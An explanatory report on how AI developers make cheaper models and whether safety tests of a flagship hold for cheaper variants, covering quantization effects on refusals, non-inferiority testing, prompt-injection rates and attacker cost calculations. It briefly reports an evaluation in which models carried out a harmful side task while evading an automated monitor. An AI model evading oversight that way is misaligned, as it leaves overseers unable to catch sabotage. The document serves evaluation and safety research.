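# Safety and reliability when AI developers ship cheaper models

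## How AI developers make a new generation cheaper to run

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI released two language models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, at half the price or less of the models they replaced. Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and businesses that build on them pay per million tokens. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million tokens of input (what the customer sends) and $10 per million tokens of output (what the model writes), down from $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, costs $0.10 and $0.50, down from $0.20 and $1.20 for its predecessor. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that OpenAI attributed the lower prices to better inference, meaning the way it runs a trained model, and better caching, meaning the reuse of computation it has already done.

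Price cuts like this now come every few months, usually together with a newly trained model. People who depended on the old model then need to know whether the cheaper one is as capable, safe and reliable. They can't tell from the size of the discount, because developers lower their prices in very different ways. Some methods should not change the model's behaviour at all, while others replace the model with a new one.

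"Half price" also depends on the starting price, because the September halving came on top of earlier cuts. At launch, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 and $30 and Luna $1 and $6, according to the OpenAI post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. At the end of July, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and that of Terra, the mid-range model, by 20%, as it announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). In August, *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (VeitB, 2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, announced a three-month discount on Sol.

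| Model name | GPT-5.6 at launch | GPT-5.6 in September 2026 | GPT-6 in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | – | – | $10 / $50 |
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 (promotional) | $2 / $10 |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | – |
| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |

(Dollars per million input / output tokens.)

### The product lines

Sol changed rank between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. In GPT-5.6 it was the flagship, the most capable model on offer, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). In GPT-6 a new model, Astra, became the flagship, and Sol became a cheaper variant, a lower-priced model sold beside the flagship. That autumn, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertised "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price. OpenAI also added GPT-6.1 Terra between Sol and Luna, at $1 and $5, and released GPT-6.2 versions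 of Astra and Sol in November.

OpenAI compares GPT-6 Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6 Sol is a middle model and GPT-5.6 Sol was the flagship. Customers who move from one to the other do pay half as much, but most of the saving disappears when models of the same rank are compared. GPT-5.6 Terra, the previous middle model, already cost $2 for input and $12 for output, so the middle of the range got cheaper only on output, by a sixth. Astra, OpenAI's best model, costs twice as much for input as GPT-5.6 Sol did at launch, and two thirds more for output.

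Anthropic ranks its Claude models Haiku, Sonnet and Opus from the cheapest up, with Fable and Mythos above them. In July, Haiku 4.5 was the cheapest, at $1 and $5 (Willison, 2026). Sonnet 5 costs the same as GPT-6 Sol. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 and $40, according to *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026).

### What it costs to serve a model

Serving cost is what the developer spends on chips, power and buildings to run a trained model for its users. Training is a separate expense, which the developer pays before the model has any users. Most of the serving cost goes on arithmetic and on moving numbers in and out of memory, and the two stages of producing an answer use the hardware differently.

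The model first processes all the prompt's tokens together in one pass, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy. For each token, the machine stores two lists of numbers per layer of the network, called keys and values, in a key-value cache. The model reuses them when it processes later tokens. It then generates its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the previous one. For each new token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the trained network) from memory and also read the key-value cache.

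Some invented but realistic figures show what dominates. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each fills 200 gigabytes. Suppose it has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, again at two bytes. That comes to about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 3.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. A machine with a single user then moves about 203 gigabytes to produce one token. If it serves fifty such users at once, in a batch, it fetches the weights once per step for all of them. With W for the weights, b for the number of users in the batch and K for one user's cache, the traffic per token is

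W/b + K = 200/50 + 3.3 = 7.3 gigabytes,

a saving of more than 95%. Batching does nothing for K, since every conversation has its own cache. That is why long conversations stay expensive, and why memory limits how many users fit on a machine.

The remaining factor is the number of tokens per answer. Current models write out reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much reasoning the model writes.

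OpenAI's prices roughly reflect this. In the GPT-6 line, an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it can read from a cache.

### Three groups of methods

Prompt caching is the simplest of the methods that should leave the output unchanged. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the machine reuses the keys and values stored for that text instead of recomputing them. The match has to be exact from the first token, so OpenAI's software for agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) adds new material only at the end of the history and lists its tools in a fixed order. OpenAI raised the share of text read from the cache for GPT-6. GitHub, a large customer, found that the share of prompt tokens needing fresh processing fell by more than half across billions of requests,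 according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026).

Speculative decoding avoids running the large model separately for every token. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which takes little longer than generating one token because most of the time goes to fetching the weights. The exact form of this check preserves the large model's probabilities. If a proposed token has probability p under the large model and q under the draft model, the system accepts it with probability min(1, p/q). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p exceeds q, in proportion to p − q. For example, if the draft model would write "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while the large model is evenly split, the system keeps every "no" and five out of six "yes" proposals. It replaces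 the rejected sixth, which is 10% of all cases, with "no", so each answer appears 50% of the time, as it would with the large model alone.

A looser acceptance rule is faster but gives up that guarantee. OpenAI reports that a better draft model made token generation more than 15% more efficient for GPT-5.6, but it doesn't say which acceptance rule it uses.

Developers also cut costs by using hardware more efficiently. They spread requests evenly over machines, tune batch sizes to the workload, and rewrite kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on the chip. According to OpenAI, kernel work saves 20% of serving cost. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the production kernels, and OpenAI invested in tools to check that they are correct, which is sensible because a faulty kernel would silently change every answer. Even a correct kernel may add the same numbers in a different order, which alters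 the last digits of the result and occasionally changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

**Methods that alter an existing model.** Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. Four bits allow only sixteen different values, so if those lie 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.317 becomes 0.30. This shrinks the 200-gigabyte model above to about 50 gigabytes, but the rounding errors carry into every later calculation. Their effects depend on the method and on how much precision the developer removes. Pruning deletes weights, or whole layers, that seem to contribute little. Cache compression rounds the stored keys and values or discards those of older tokens, which can lead the model to stop following an instruction from early in the conversation.

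Unlike the other methods in this group, lowering reasoning effort leaves the model's weights unchanged. But it changes the output customers get, so it counts as an alteration for safety testing.

**Some methods replace the model.** Developers can use a smaller network, or a sparse one, which uses only a few of its sub-networks to produce each token, so a very large model needs only about as much computation per token as a small one. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Routing changes the service without changing either model, by sending easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large one.

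OpenAI suggests that customers route work between models themselves, using Sol to plan a piece of software and Luna to write the well-specified parts. The setting a user picks in OpenAI's own menus can also change which model answers. On the enterprise plans that OpenAI's rate card covers, the medium, high and extra-high settings use GPT-6 Sol, while the "Pro" setting uses Astra.

### What outsiders can identify

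Outsiders can usually tell when a developer has replaced a commercial model, because the new one has a new name and often its own system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests at release. OpenAI said that it trained GPT-6 Sol and Luna with methods similar to Astra's, so GPT-6 Sol is a new model rather than GPT-5.6 Sol running on better-tuned machines. But outsiders can't tell from the name whether the new network is smaller, sparser or a distilled copy of a larger one.

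Customers can see prompt caching on their bills, and they can often set reasoning effort themselves. They can't see quantization, pruning or cache compression in the same way. A developer can apply these to a model already on sale without changing its name, and customers would notice at most small differences in the answers, which vary between runs anyway. A user in the August forum thread remarked that OpenAI had stopped putting dates on its model versions, starting with GPT-5.6. Dated names had at least given customers a fixed release to refer to.

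Developers' published accounts only partly explain how they cut costs. OpenAI's engineering post on GPT-5.6 lists load balancing, kernels, speculative decoding and caching, but not quantization, pruning or distillation. This omission is weak evidence that OpenAI did without them, and no evidence about GPT-6. The published savings, 20% off serving cost and 15% more efficient generation, compound to roughly 30% (0.80/1.15 ≈ 0.70), well short of the 80% cut in Luna's price a day later. Terra's price fell by 20% and Sol's did not change. OpenAI says load balancing cut costs "dramatically" but gives no number, so it may explain part of the difference. A thinner profit margin may explain another part. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

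In the September case, comparing GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol, as most people want to do, therefore combines the effects of new training, better caching, unspecified changes to inference and a new price, which all arrived on the same day. If the new model behaves better or worse, the lower cost is one of several possible causes.

### Price per token and cost per task

A model's price can change even when the cost of serving it does not. According to Franzen's price comparison, the price of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash doubles on 1 January 2027, when a promotion ends, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek charges twice as much for its V4-Pro model at peak hours as off-peak.

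What a customer spends on a job depends on the number of tokens as well. OpenAI's formula multiplies each kind of token (fresh input, cached input, output) by its rate and adds up the results. Take a job with 3 million tokens of fresh input and 1 million of output:

- On GPT-5.6 Sol it costs 3 × $4 + 1 × $20 = $32.
- On GPT-6 Sol, with the same number of tokens, it costs 3 × $2 + 1 × $10 = $16.
- If GPT-6 Sol writes 60% more to finish the job, it costs 3 × $2 + 1.6 × $10 = $22.

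In the last case, a 50% price cut saves the customer only 31%, and at 2.6 million output tokens it saves nothing. Caching, by contrast, lowers the cost. If 2 million of the 3 million input tokens repeat earlier text, the customer pays $2.50 to write the first million to the cache, $0.40 for the repeats and $10 for the output, for a total of $12.90 instead of $16.

On his weblog, Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and publishes what the drawing cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens are 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra's. At high effort, the cost of the drawing fell from 18.37 cents to 11.55, a larger drop than the price cut alone would produce. At maximum effort, it rose from 63.21 cents to 88.71 despite the cheaper tokens, because the newer model wrote more of them. The request is only a few words long, so nearly all of the cost is for output, which at the listed prices works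 out to about 22,000 tokens for the newer model and under 13,000 for the older one. These are single drawings, and another attempt might give different results.

OpenAI reports the opposite on longer work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). A 20% price cut alone would have left 80% of the cost, so the rest of the saving must come from caching, whose price fell by 60%, and from shorter work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that both models need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks.

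*GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Luna's cost per task on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, fell by 58% at high effort. Luna's output price also fell by 58%, so the model probably used about as many tokens on that test as its predecessor.

### Capability, safety and reliability

Capability is what a model can do under favorable conditions, such as the hardest problem it can solve or the longest task it can complete. This is mostly what benchmarks measure and what developers report when they launch a model.

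Reliability is how consistently a model does what it is able to do. Small differences in reliability matter a lot when a task has many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a twenty-step task without error in about 36% of attempts (0.95 to the power of 20). Halving the error rate raises this to 60%. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol makes about half as many factual mistakes as its predecessor. This is a claim about reliability, but OpenAI measured it on conversations in which users had already flagged an error, so it does not give the error rate in ordinary use.

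Safety is how well a model, together with the protections around it, avoids causing harm. This includes refusing to help with an attack and being honest about its own work. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Sol and Luna were more honest about their work than their GPT-5.6 counterparts. A more capable model can be less safe because its help is more useful to an attacker.

A safeguard, meaning any protection against misuse, can be built into a model or placed around it. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, so a developer that replaces the model has to repeat the training or carry its effects over and check that they survived. A filter that checks the model's output is separate from the model, so the developer can use the same filter on Astra, Sol and Luna. However, the filter costs the same to run on Luna as on Astra, while Luna's output sells for a hundredth of the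 price, so filtering Luna may not be worth the cost.

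## When test results for an expensive model also hold for a cheaper one

A test for dangerous abilities, like a filter, costs about as much on a cheap model as on an expensive one. Some of these tests need human experts and volunteers as well as computing time, so a developer that sells several models of one generation has good reason to run the full set only on the best of them. The argument for doing so is short:

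1. The flagship is below a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy demands stronger safeguards.
2. The cheaper variant is no more capable than the flagship in the respect that the threshold concerns.
3. Therefore the cheaper variant is below the threshold too.

If A is a model's ability in that respect and T is the threshold, then A(cheaper) ≤ A(flagship) < T, so the cheaper model is also below the threshold. This extends what safety researchers call an inability argument, the claim that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even without safeguards. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers at the time relied mainly on inability arguments to show that their models could not cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic (2026) used the extended version for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

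A flagship's test results can show that a weaker, cheaper model is below a capability threshold only if the flagship itself is below it. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra at its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Sol is weaker than Astra, but it could be above or below that threshold. OpenAI therefore has to test Sol separately or give it Astra's safeguards without knowing whether it needs them.

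### Where the ordering fails

The cheaper model has to be weaker at the particular skill the threshold concerns, but developers often know only that it is weaker in general. Anthropic describes Haiku 5.5 as less capable than its most advanced models. Yet on the part of one biology test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, Haiku did better than Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both ranked above it. Anthropic still placed Haiku below the higher threshold for biological weapons, because it estimated that Haiku's overall abilities in this area were below those of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which don't reach the threshold themselves. It added that Haiku struggled to design new sequences from its predictions and to complete long research tasks. The estimate seems reasonable, but Anthropic had given Haiku only automated biology tests, without human experts or participants, because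 it did not consider Haiku a frontier model. It therefore relied on Haiku's lower ranking both to reach its conclusion and to decide how thoroughly to test for exceptions.

Progress between generations is also uneven across skills. The security firm Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while the old one solved 34. On separate tasks about evading detection, the new model scored 52% and the old one 51%, so ranking them by overall hacking ability would wrongly predict a gap in evasion. This suggests that a cheaper variant with slightly different training could be better than its own flagship at a particular skill.

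Averages make such exceptions hard to see. Suppose a flagship scores 80 on each of ten skills, while the cheaper model scores 70 on nine of them and 95 on the tenth. The cheaper model's average is 72.5, well below the flagship's, but if the danger threshold for the tenth skill is 90, only the cheaper model has crossed it. Real averages can be much closer. On Anthropic's index, which combines many tests into one score, Sonnet 5.5 got 167.93 and Opus 5.5 got 169.12. With a gap this small, Sonnet could easily be ahead on some of the tests.

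Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, developed a way to check whether a model has become worse at a single task while its average barely moved. They find the task with the largest drop relative to its statistical noise, then simulate how large the worst drop among that many tasks would be by chance. A safety tester could run the same check in reverse to find out whether the cheaper model's biggest lead over the flagship is more than luck.

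The claim that the flagship is below the threshold can also be wrong, because it depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists what an inability argument requires. The model must fail the test tasks even after fine-tuning (extra training on such tasks), fine-tuning must reliably bring out these abilities, and the testers must be about as good as real users at finding dangerous strategies. The model must also stay incapable as people modify it after release. If the testers underestimate the flagship's abilities, the upper limit they infer for every cheaper model will also be too low.

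Elicitation can also distort the comparison between the two models. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had to carry out a harmful side task without being caught by an automated monitor that could not read the model's reasoning. Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. The gap arose partly because Haiku often declined to try. A low score on such a test can reflect unwillingness as well as inability, and an attacker may be able to remove the unwillingness.

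Test results also depend on how large a budget each model gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) plots how far models get in a simulated attack as they use more tokens, up to 100 million per run. Tokens from GPT-6 Sol cost a fifth as much as tokens from GPT-6 Astra. Sol could therefore do worse than Astra when both get the same number of tokens, but better when both get the same amount of money, which is the comparison that matters to an attacker with a limited budget.

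### Refusal, honesty and reliability

A capability threshold is an upper limit, so if the flagship stays below it, a cheaper model that is no more capable does too. For refusals, honesty, resistance to attack and reliability, people need a lower limit, such as a minimum rate of refusing harmful requests or getting steps right. Knowing that the cheaper model is no better than the flagship doesn't establish that minimum, because the cheaper model could be any amount worse.

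A test of an expensive model can understate a cheaper model's vulnerability to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. On a benchmark that gave attackers up to 15 attempts, they succeeded in 1.0% of cases against Opus 5.5, the more capable model, and in 7.1% against the cheaper Haiku 5.5.

Other kinds of behaviour don't follow the order of capability. Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of harmful computer-use tasks, Opus 5.5 refused 79.5%, and Mythos 5.1, which is more capable than Haiku, refused 87.5%. The test had 112 tasks, so the three-point gap between Haiku and Opus could easily be chance, but refusals show no sign of rising or falling steadily with ability. In a test of whether models stick to what they believe under pressure, Sonnet 5.5 did better than Opus 5.5 and worse than its own predecessor, Sonnet 5.

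This is to be expected, since each new model goes through its own refusal training. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for measuring refusals even in models too weak to be dangerous, because the results show whether the training will keep working as models become more capable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists malfunctions among the risks that have little to do with dangerous capabilities. For example, a weak model can do as much damage as a strong one by deleting the wrong files.

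Some detectors don't carry over to a cheaper model either. An activation classifier reads a model's internal signals while it writes, to catch harmful content early. In the simplest version, the signals at one layer are a list of several thousand numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight learned from examples, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. A smaller network usually has a shorter list, so the old weights can't be applied. A separately trained network of the same size may represent the same idea with a different pattern of numbers, in which case the classifier still runs but its alarms are unreliable. Quantization doesn't change the network's layout, so the old classifier may keep working on a quantized copy, but the developer has to check that the threshold is still right. A filter that reads only the finished text avoids these problems.

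### What a lower price does for an attacker

A cheaper model can be the better choice for an attacker even if it is weaker at the dangerous task, because the attacker can often tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is c/p, and the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

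Suppose the more expensive model succeeds in 2% of attempts at $1 each, and the cheaper one in 1.5% at $0.50 each:

- **Cost per success.** It falls from $1/0.02 = $50 to $0.50/0.015, or about $33.
- **Chance of success with $50.** The expensive model gets 50 attempts, and 1 − 0.98^50 is 64%. The cheaper one gets 100, and 1 − 0.985^100 is 78%.

The cheaper model is a quarter less likely than the expensive one to succeed at each attempt, but it is still more useful to the attacker because its price is lower by a larger proportion. At a success rate of 1%, it would cost the attacker as much per success as the expensive model.

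The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which may not be true of repeated attempts against a single target. Suppose the expensive model has a 10% chance per attempt against 20% of targets and no chance against the rest. Its average success rate is still 2%. If the cheaper model has the same 10% chance against only 15% of targets, its average is 1.5%. An attacker who spends the $50 on one target now succeeds about 20% of the time with the expensive model and 15% with the cheaper one, because extra attempts don't help against a target the model can't break into. The original figures still hold for an attacker who doesn't care which target they break into, because they can switch to a new one after every failure.

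The cost of an attempt also includes more than tokens. If checking each result takes a dollar's worth of the attacker's time, an attempt costs $2 with the expensive model and $1.50 with the cheaper one. At success rates of 2% and 1.5%, a success then costs $100 with either model. Cheap tokens therefore matter most for attacks in which software can check the result.

AISI has measured the cost of one such attack, breaking into a computer network. AISI's hardest test, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, took 15.4 hours and used 73.1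 million tokens, while the median GPT-6 Astra run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so p is close to 1 and a success costs roughly as much as a run. The $168 is about $2.30 per million tokens, while the list price for fresh input is $8 per million. Most of the tokens were presumably repeated text billed at the cached rate, so cheaper caching also makes attacks cheaper. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so a lower price would not have changed its result.

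The test was easier for the models because nobody was defending the network and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. Zorz also reports AISI's view that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

AISI did not include a cheaper model from the GPT-6 generation. If GPT-6 Sol used as many tokens per run as GPT-6 Astra, at a fifth of the price, a run would cost about $86. Its cost per success would be lower than GPT-6 Astra's if it succeeded in more than one run in five, and lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's if it succeeded in more than about half. Nobody has published GPT-6 Sol's success rate, and it can't be inferred from tests of the flagship.

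One reply is that defenders can search their own systems for flaws at the same low price per token as attackers. The UK government is already trying out frontier models in its own cyber defence, as it describes in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Cheaper models help where defenders can find and repair a weakness before someone exploits it. They help less where repairs are slow, and hardly at all with harms that have no equivalent of a software patch.

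A second reply is that developers can limit the number of attempts by banning accounts. If a ban comes after ten attempts, the expensive model in the example gives an 18% chance of success and the cheaper one 14%, so the price no longer matters. But the developer has to recognise the attempts as attacks, and a banned attacker can open a new account. Bans also can't stop someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. In 2025, AISI estimated that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, and it has since measured a smaller gap.

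### Testing whether a cheaper model is worse

The developer has to test the cheaper model to learn how well it refuses or how often it fails, and then compare the results with the old model's. A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that the two are equal. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that a non-significant result fits both equal performance and a test too small to detect the difference. A developer that wanted to find no difference could therefore run fewer prompts. Suppose each model gets 1,000 harmful prompts, and the old one complies with 10 and the new one with 11. That difference is not significant on any standard test, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.8 percentage points to a rise of 1.0, so the new model might comply twice as often as the old one.

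A non-inferiority test shifts the burden of proof. Drug regulators accept such tests when a company compares a new medicine with an established one. The company first sets a margin M, the largest loss it would accept, and then has to show that the true loss is smaller. For a model's failure rate f, the two hypotheses are

H₀: f(new) − f(old) ≥ M, and H₁: f(new) − f(old) < M.

The new model passes only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is below M. With a margin M of 0.5 percentage points, the model in the example fails because its interval extends to 1.0. If it had the same failure rates on 10,000 prompts, the interval would extend only to 0.38 and the model would pass.

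The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) uses this method only to show that a drug works. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) extends it to side effects, where a company has to rule out an unacceptably large increase in risk. That is closer to what an AI developer needs to show about a cheaper model. The test is still rare in AI. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none came with a margin set in advance.

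One reason may be the number of prompts that a proper comparison takes. To detect a rise in failures from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing a rise of that size) at the 5% level (a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed), each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

prompts. For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, that is about 7,700 prompts per model. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.15%, it is about 78,000. Short questions in such numbers are affordable, but a test in which the model works on a computer for an hour is not. These figures also assume that the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of the same request provide less information than ten different requests.

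Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because only the prompts on which they disagree help show which is worse. Kübler and colleagues count only these disagreements and test whether the new model is wrong more often than chance would explain. If two equally accurate models disagree on 100 prompts, the new one will be wrong on 65 or more of them about 0.2% of the time. On roughly 20,000 questions, the researchers could detect a drop in accuracy of 0.3 percentage points.

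When failures are rare, pairing reduces the number of prompts needed only to the extent that the two models fail on the same prompts. About 1,600 prompts are enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.5% if the new model fails on every prompt the old one did, plus some others. If the two models fail on entirely different prompts, pairing doesn't reduce the number needed.

A large test can still miss a difference between two models if the prompts are badly chosen. Two models look identical if the prompts are so easy that both refuse every one, or if the attacks are so hard to resist that both comply with every one. Similarly, two medicines can look equally good in a drug trial because neither worked. The European guideline's preferred remedy is to add a placebo group where ethical. A model tester could add a third model known to be worse, such as a copy with its refusal training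 removed, and check that it scores worse.

A new model can pass the test and still be worse than the old one. If the old model fails on 1.0% of 100,000 prompts and the new one on 1.2%, the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.11 to 0.29 points. That is within a margin of half a point, but it is entirely above zero, which shows that the new model fails more often. Over a billion requests like those in the test, the difference comes to two million extra failures. Small losses can also add up when each model is compared only with its predecessor. If the failure rate starts at 1%, five replacements that are each worse by just under half a point could all pass and bring it to almost 3.5%. To prevent this, the developer has to compare each new model with the same early one, or set a failure rate that no model may exceed.

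## Experiments on compressing a model after training

An old and a new model are easiest to compare when both had the same training. Researchers can compress an open-weight model and give the original and compressed versions the same prompts. Any difference beyond random variation then comes from the compression.

### How quantization works

When quantization rounds a model's numbers to a grid of allowed values, a scale sets how far apart those values lie. Suppose a 4-bit format stores whole numbers from −7 to 7, and the model has the weights 0.35, −0.12, 0.07 and 0.02:

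1. The largest weight sets the scale, 0.35/7 = 0.05.
2. Dividing each weight by the scale gives 7, −2.4, 1.4 and 0.4.
3. Rounding gives 7, −2, 1 and 0, which the machine stores together with the scale.
4. When the model runs, the machine multiplies by the scale again and gets 0.35, −0.10, 0.05 and 0.

Three of the four weights are now off by 0.02. If the first weight were 3.5 instead of 0.35, the scale would be 0.5 and the other three would all become zero. Unusually large numbers, known as outliers, are common in language models. Many formats limit the error they cause by giving each small group of numbers its own scale. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, a group has 16 numbers, according to *ReSET* (2026), so an outlier can distort at most 15 others.

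Better methods choose the rounding using calibration data, a small sample of text run through the model. GPTQ rounds the weights one at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to cancel the error on that text. AWQ rescales the weights that multiply large inputs so they lose less precision. If the sample contains no harmful requests, neither method specifically preserves refusals. Some formats also round the activations, the intermediate results that the model computes for each token, which saves more but adds more error.

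### Answers that change while the score stays level

Developers of compression methods usually check them by measuring accuracy on benchmarks, which can miss many changed answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) applied six quantization schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and ran seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most about two points, yet up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights caused hardly any flips.

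The flips cancel out because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-2-70B gave its first choice an average lead of 76 percentage points over the second when it was right, and 43 when it was wrong. Rounding errors can overturn a small lead more easily, so they change a larger share of the wrong answers. In the 13-billion-weight version at 4 bits, 8.7% of the right answers and 16.9% of the wrong ones changed. If such a model got 500 of 1,000 questions right before compression, about 44 right answers and 85 wrong ones would change. Its score would stay level if roughly half of those 85 became correct.

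Changes in refusals are less able to cancel each other out. If a model refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, compression can add at most 10 refusals but remove up to 990.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) extended this work to nine families of compression methods. The share of flipped answers roughly equaled the total variation distance between the original and compressed models, which is half the sum of the differences in their probabilities for each answer. If the original gives two answers 60% and 40%, and the compressed copy gives them 55% and 45%, the distance is 5 points. A developer can therefore use the probabilities to estimate the number of flips, but not to tell whether the flips make the model safer or less safe.

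### Refusals at 8, 4 and 2 bits

Most models compressed to 8 bits refuse about as often as before. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Refusal rates changed by at most 2.6 percentage points in the 8-bit version of GGUF, a file format popular for running models on one's own computer. In the developer's own tests, reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the 16-bit version of the Beam model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, and the 8-bit version 89.7%.

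*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results at 8 bits. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 0.3% of harmful requests before quantization and between 10.5% and 41.7% afterwards, depending on the method. But three of the four methods also retrain the model on new text, which can weaken refusals even when the text is harmless. For these three, going from 8 bits to 4 added less than two percentage points, so the retraining probably did more damage than the rounding. The result for AWQ, which involves no retraining, is harder to explain. The study also reports a much higher AWQ figure of 42.4% at 4 bits, but that test changed how the model picks its tokens as well, and the unquantized model answered 25.1% under the same settings.

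The results at 4 bits vary widely. Beam's NVFP4 version refused 88.5% of harmful requests, almost exactly as many as the original. But in 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models that Kadadekar tested, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points while the measured quality of the text improved or fell by less than two points. A developer that checked only quality would have approved all seven. The refusal rate fell most in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model whose quality score rose by eight points.

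The best method for one model can be the worst for another. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, applied four methods to two models and measured how often they gave safe answers to 1,067 difficult questions:

| Precision and method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (original) | 93.1% | 84.8% |
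| 4 bits, QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| 4 bits, QuIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| 2 bits, AQLM | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| 2 bits, QuIP# | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK, which leaves the most important numbers unrounded, preserved Llama's safety completely but damaged Mistral's more than any other 4-bit method. At 2 bits, both models became less safe. But AQLM at 2 bits preserved Llama's safety better than QuIP# did at 4 bits, so the number of bits alone doesn't predict how much safety a model loses.

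A heavily compressed model can also look more dangerous than it is because its answers stop making sense. Five linguists labelled the Llama answers by hand and found that 2-bit QuIP# raised the share of unsafe answers from 7.4% to 13.5%, and the share of gibberish and repetition from 0.7% to 6.3%. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports a more extreme case in Qwen3-1.7B. A simple 4-bit method raised the share of unsafe requests that the model appeared to fulfil from 57% to 78%, but it also raised the share of incoherent replies from 3% to 42% and cut the model's coding score from 41% to 9%.

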